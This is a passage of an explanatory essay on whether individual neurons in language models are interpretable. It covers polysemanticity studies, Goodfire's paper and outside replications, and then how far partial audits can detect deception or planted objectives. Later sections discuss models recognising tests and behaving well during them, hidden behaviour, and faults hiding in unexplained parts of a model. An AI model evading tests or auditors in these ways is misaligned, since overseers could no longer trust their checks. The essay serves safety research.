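The "do it yourself" neuron could well be interpretable, since someone can state what it responds to and the statement may survive testing. But the statement is a short list, and you can't guess the last item from the first. Cammarata seems comfortable with this, because in his view such a neuron has a small family of meanings, which share it because the network represents them similarly. Nanda could accept that description and still call the neuron polysemantic.

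A stricter definition can give the opposite impression. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the sets of most active neurons for the two classes in a film review dataset overlap by more than 60%. But two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%, and a neuron that responded only to films would count as polysemantic because it would be in both sets.

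The figures also depend on whether an auditor counts weak activations. According to Cammarata, one neuron activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him. Cammarata says that including weak activations usually adds related meanings without making the neuron unintelligible. When he counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were small.

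The SoLU team also trusted strong activations, and later regretted it. Cammarata answers that auditors should use each neuron's natural range rather than apply the same percentile to all neurons. He also attributes some of the apparent mixing to tools. One of his tools evaluated the Titanic neuron using only the preceding text, so it did not detect that many of the "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat".

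Other critics objected to how much the essay claims on this evidence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and complained that the essay would give people outside the field unrealistic ideas about it. Hilton's number doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because labelling most neurons falls far short of explaining what the network does with them.

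Cammarata doesn't put much weight on his percentages. He writes that he kept them because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number, and that why things share a neuron matters much more. But deciding why also takes judgement, since a person who knows that two meanings share a neuron can often think of a connection. It would help to run a blind test in which judges see pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different ones, and try to tell which are which. If they couldn't, the auditor would be supplying the connections.

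Goodfire's commercial interest is another reason to want independent tests. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The title of *Thinking in Silico*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, mentions a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. A company that sells such tools benefits if customers believe networks are readable. Balsam's forecast is more modest than the essay's title. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream.

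### The technical paper

Goodfire published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the 90% audit. This Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and skips the rest. The five authors, who include Cammarata, draw more careful conclusions than he does in his essay. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that what counts as a single concept is partly a matter of choice.

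They therefore looked at what neurons do in circuits. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which it works the same way, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly important, and the rest had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This improves on judging whether pieces of text look alike, because the grouping depends on causes inside the model.

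They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most of what the neurons contribute comes from the strong activations that are easiest to explain. This is limited reassurance for a safety auditor, because rare features have little effect on the average loss, and the model could have lost many of them completely with only a 2.9% increase.

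In the last set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since even a roughly correct description can separate a text about Colorado from one about cookery. In a harder test, called simulation, the judge model predicted the activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The predictions repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a test could repair. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

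These results support the claim that short descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when strongly active. They don't reproduce the 90% estimate, which came from a different model and counting method.

### Tests from outside Goodfire

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon tested how well the result about weak activations generalised, applying the same limit, a 2.9% increase in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's model also looks less sparse if you include the expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. It then needs about 12% of its neurons.

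In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron can look specialised because the router sends it only one kind of text. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. These findings don't measure what the neurons mean, and inneratom-ai announced a separate test of the 90% claim.

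The strongest support from outside the company comes from two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom did the work on its fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they found a neuron that contributes to the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. An older automated description, based on when the neuron was active, did not mention John. The neuron's single function is obvious from its output, even though its inputs look mixed.

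They used the Jacobian lens to read these outputs, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, with only the strength and sign varying, so its output can look unified even if the situations that activate it have nothing else in common. The lens also expresses everything in words, so it might miss a contribution that no single word describes.

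In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models altered by further training. These results would be hard to explain if neurons were arbitrary mixtures. But a neuron can be useful for detection without having only one meaning, and the results don't show whether an auditor can do without combinations of neurons.

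### What would follow for SoLU

The implications for SoLU have to be inferred. Its evaluators had one or two minutes per neuron and recognised a rule in about 35% of neurons from ordinary models. If Cammarata is right, many of the other 65% had a main function that the evaluators missed. He says that some of the most common neurons in current models track feelings or social cues, such as righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative, which few people would think of in two minutes. Part of SoLU's improvement, from 35% to 60%, may then have come from making neurons easier to recognise rather than from separating mixed ones. This would also fit the weak result for the largest model, whose neurons the researchers thought might represent more sophisticated concepts.

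The case for a forced tradeoff would also be weaker if ordinary neurons mostly hold related meanings, because making a neuron clean would not necessarily displace many unrelated features. The drop in performance before the researchers added LayerNorm would then need another explanation. SoLU shrinks weak activations and weakens neurons that are active together, which could plausibly explain the drop. If a neuron's weak activations carry useful related meanings, such as steam engines for the Titanic neuron, suppressing them would harm the model even without superposition.

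Cammarata could still be right about ordinary models even if the suspicion about SoLU is correct. SoLU makes neurons compete in a way that ordinary activation functions do not, and that might create hidden features. If so, it would be better to keep ordinary activation functions and study the neurons that training produces.

The "left" and "right" neuron from the SoLU experiment could be used to test recursive generalization. At low activations, it responds to texts that seem unrelated. If most of them turn out to concern directions, pairs or parts of the body in some less obvious way, they would count as offshoots, and the evidence for smuggling would be weaker. If no such connection is found, and removing the low activations makes the model worse at predicting those texts, recursive generalization would not explain that neuron.

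## Does an unexplained remainder cancel the safety gain?

Every method described so far leaves part of the model unexplained. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error, and SoLU may hide features at low activations. Cammarata does not yet understand every neuron he has audited. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether a partly explained model is safer, largely because some want to use interpretability to find problems and others want to use it to certify that there are none.

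### Finding a fault and ruling one out

To find a fault, a reviewer has to understand only the part of the model that contains it. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule did not need to explain all the other patterns in the data. The auditors who discovered a planted objective also left most of the model unexplained, but their finding was still valid.

A certificate is a claim about the whole model. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that no feature for deception takes part in a given circuit, and Amodei hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks. An auditor can't support claims like these without knowing what the unexplained parts do.

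Suppose a reviewer understands 900 of a model's 1,000 parts. It is tempting to conclude that she has a 90% chance of catching a fault. That is right only if the fault sits in a single part, is equally likely to be in any of them, and is something she would recognise when she saw it. Under other assumptions, the same 90% gives very different results:

| Where the fault is | Chance that she catches it |
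|---|---|
| In one part, with every part equally likely | 90% |
| In one part, with each unexplained part 5 times as likely as an explained one | 64% |
| In one part, with each unexplained part 20 times as likely | 31% |
| Spread over five random parts, and she has to understand all five | 59% |
| Spread over five random parts, and understanding any one is enough | over 99.9% |

The low figures are realistic because sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features, so a fault that rarely appears is more likely than most to be in the unexplained part, where she can't see it. But a fault that leaves traces in many places is easier to catch than you would expect from the 90%. The planted objective, for instance, was active in every conversation the researchers tried.

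Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If she catches 90% of faults, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.1%. If she catches 31%, a clean report lowers it only to about 7.1%. In both cases, any fault she reports is real. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to that of a real audit.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether you would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure that you hadn't missed a mechanism for deception. The unexplained part may also be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

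One reader of Nanda's post suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. This would lower performance somewhat, but anything that might be hidden in the unexplained part could no longer do harm. Another reader agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was about.

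Nanda thought the idea might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers now use. With current tools, the part people believe they understand could still contain a lot they don't, for example in the exact values of activations or in latents with slightly wrong labels. The scores in a concept bottleneck can leak information in the same way.

Another commenter argued that developers don't need a complete list of a model's features and may only need to know whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one generation of models to the next. A partial measurement could show this if the measured part stays representative. But if deception shifted into the unexplained part, the measured level would fall and developers would draw the wrong conclusion.

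### When a readable model is more dangerous than an opaque one

In his reaction to the SoLU paper, Gwern wrote that "the only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model". He put the second "interpretable" in quotation marks because he meant a model that only looks as if people can read it. The extra danger comes from what people do once they believe they understand such a model, which may behave no worse than an opaque one.

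Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a company's restrictions stop nine out of ten faulty models from doing harm. Before any inspection, the chance of harm is 1%. If the reviewer who catches 31% of faults then finds none, the chance falls to about 0.7% with the restrictions still in place. If the company lifts them because of the clean report, it rises to about 7%. The inspection can therefore make the company's use of the model safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it adds to the other safeguards or replaces them.

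A commenter with experience in neuroscience raised the same worry on Nanda's post. He feared that people would be too confident that their methods catch everything and would make decisions on that basis. Training a model to look good under an interpretability tool may also make the tool less reliable, because the training can change what the tool shows without changing what the model does.

Researchers can also mislead themselves when nothing in the model is hidden. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe doing this with BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The ones from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, the ones from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, and the ones from novels described characters taking something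 out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but anyone who had seen only one list would have been wrong about the other two.

The researchers then examined 25 random neurons. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples but only 14% of the random ones, so they were not just imagining patterns. But across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

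Bolukbasi and colleagues think one cause is that each collection occupies its own region of the space in which BERT represents sentences. Sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the strongest examples from one collection may resemble one another because they are neighbours, even if the neuron doesn't represent what they share.

In the BERT study, random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases. The study's "neurons" are the individual numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, not the MLP activations discussed in the rest of this account. The study therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons lack a single meaning.

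It is risky to interpret a neuron using only the examples that activate it most strongly in one collection of text. An auditor who does this has the same problem as someone who relies on behavioural tests, because both have seen the model only on the inputs they chose. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Makelov et al. (2023) claim that certain methods of intervening on a model can produce illusory explanations. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition.

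### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see inside?

The safety argument also assumes that people who can see how a model reaches an answer are more likely to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a simple formula.

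The researchers varied whether the formula had two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw the whole formula or only its prediction. Everyone got the same predictions, except for one flat on which the two-input and eight-input versions disagreed. On the other flats, any difference in how well people did therefore had to come from how the formula was presented.

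Most of the flats were ordinary, but a few were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made sense for typical flats. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price far too high. The researchers recorded how far people's own estimates were from this price.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the strange flats |
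|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the three-bathroom flat less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of the New York level | People corrected the three-bathroom flat less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

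People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the formula was interpretable in a straightforward sense. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. They would have done better to follow the model, which was more accurate than they were.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's details distracted people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared when a message told people to notice the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-input formula, and so had the most information, did worst on several measures.

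The first experiment also showed a small sign of false confidence. People who saw the two-input formula trusted its predictions more than people who saw only the longer formula's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates followed the model no more closely. This is weak evidence, because the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

The participants were members of the public who spent a short time with one simple model. Safety researchers who spend hours on an attribution graph may do better, though they also face far more information. Reading the formula also helped the study's researchers, who saw that it would overvalue bathrooms and chose the strange flats accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

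The formula therefore helped people looking for a weakness but hindered people trying to price a flat. This is a reason to use interpretability as a tool for dedicated auditors rather than show every user a model's workings. The researchers suggest warning users automatically about unusual cases, asking them for their own judgement first, and showing them the internals only on request.

### Meanings that lie in combinations

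An auditor with a correct label for every neuron could still miss something that several neurons represent together. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda raised this objection to Cammarata's essay in October 2026. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but the number of combinations is a real obstacle to auditing, since even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons and far more groups of three or four.

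An auditor may not have to check every combination of neurons. Two neurons can have a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects only if something later in the model responds to the two together. If that is a neuron with a single meaning, its label should show what the combination is for. Cammarata reasoned similarly when he withdrew the car circuit from *Zoom In*. But this approach is less helpful if an attention module responds to the combination, or if several later neurons do so jointly, because no single neuron's label would then describe it.

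*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes it seem more feasible to study how neurons work together. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for describing a model's computation, and they built a procedure for tracing circuits directly through neurons. This procedure would help an auditor explain a behaviour someone has already noticed, but how it would uncover a plan that has not yet affected the model's output is less clear.

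Hilton's very low estimate of how much people understand may partly reflect how little they know about such combinations. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata proposes studying a network's neurons together with the data that flows between them, but he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". He also expects the parts that contribute to deception to have a fine structure that researchers won't know until they look.

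He is still optimistic that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the answers around it. This would help with the remainder if the neurons he doesn't understand are scattered among ones he does, but it would help less if they are mostly connected to one another, because their neighbours would provide fewer clues.

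### One safeguard among several

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but his 2025 post explains why he changed his mind. He objects that people who distrust behavioural tests because a model could deceive its testers do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare the results with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent.

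He also thinks people underestimate methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Testers could edit a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They could also put the same questions to many copies of a model that can't coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. He doesn't expect these methods to be highly reliable against superintelligent systems either. He isn't very confident in his forecast about interpretability, because he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might achieve if they worked on it.

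A reader asked whether linear probes could do better, since a detector for strategic deception had reached 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and recommend spending less on the field. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation has to leave something out, and they expect that to be the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

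They also argue that the field has a poor record. In one of their examples, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a language model with 70 billion parameters and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in a particular task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, these neurons accounted for it less well.

The compression argument is strong against the hope of certifying a whole model but much weaker against the search for particular faults, since a fault may be simple even if the model is not. The asthma rule, for example, fits in a sentence. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that the returns from interpretability had been roughly nonexistent, which now looks too harsh. Anthropic's researchers have since used the Jacobian lens to study misconduct by the company's commercial models, although the misconduct was already visible in the transcripts.

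Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest, without first explaining individual neurons or circuits. This may be a more practical way to change behaviour, but it also leaves part of the model unexplained. Strengthening a pattern for honesty doesn't rule out other ways for the model to produce a dishonest answer.

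Nanda has similar doubts but still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because its errors can be less correlated with those of other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of faulty models and an interpretability audit misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 4% of faulty models get past both. If the audit misses every faulty model that the tests miss, 10% still get through, the same as with the tests alone.

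An audit that leaves much of the model unexplained can still be worth having if it catches faults that other safeguards miss. It might catch some that behavioural tests miss, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in it while its internals still show that it has recognised the test. But both methods could miss a fault that appears only in rare situations if neither the testers nor the auditors give the model inputs that trigger it.

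Some commenters on the post pointed out limits that would remain even if an audit covered more of the model. One doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that it was deceptive. Another noted that a model might do harm without any hostile thought for a detector to find, for example by confining people because it judged this good for them.

In an 80,000 Hours interview on the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and he didn't think anything else could either. He still opposed abandoning the field or cutting it back severely, and he had become enthusiastic about probes because they are simple and they work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to understand models completely and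 now prioritized work it could test on tasks connected to concrete safety goals.
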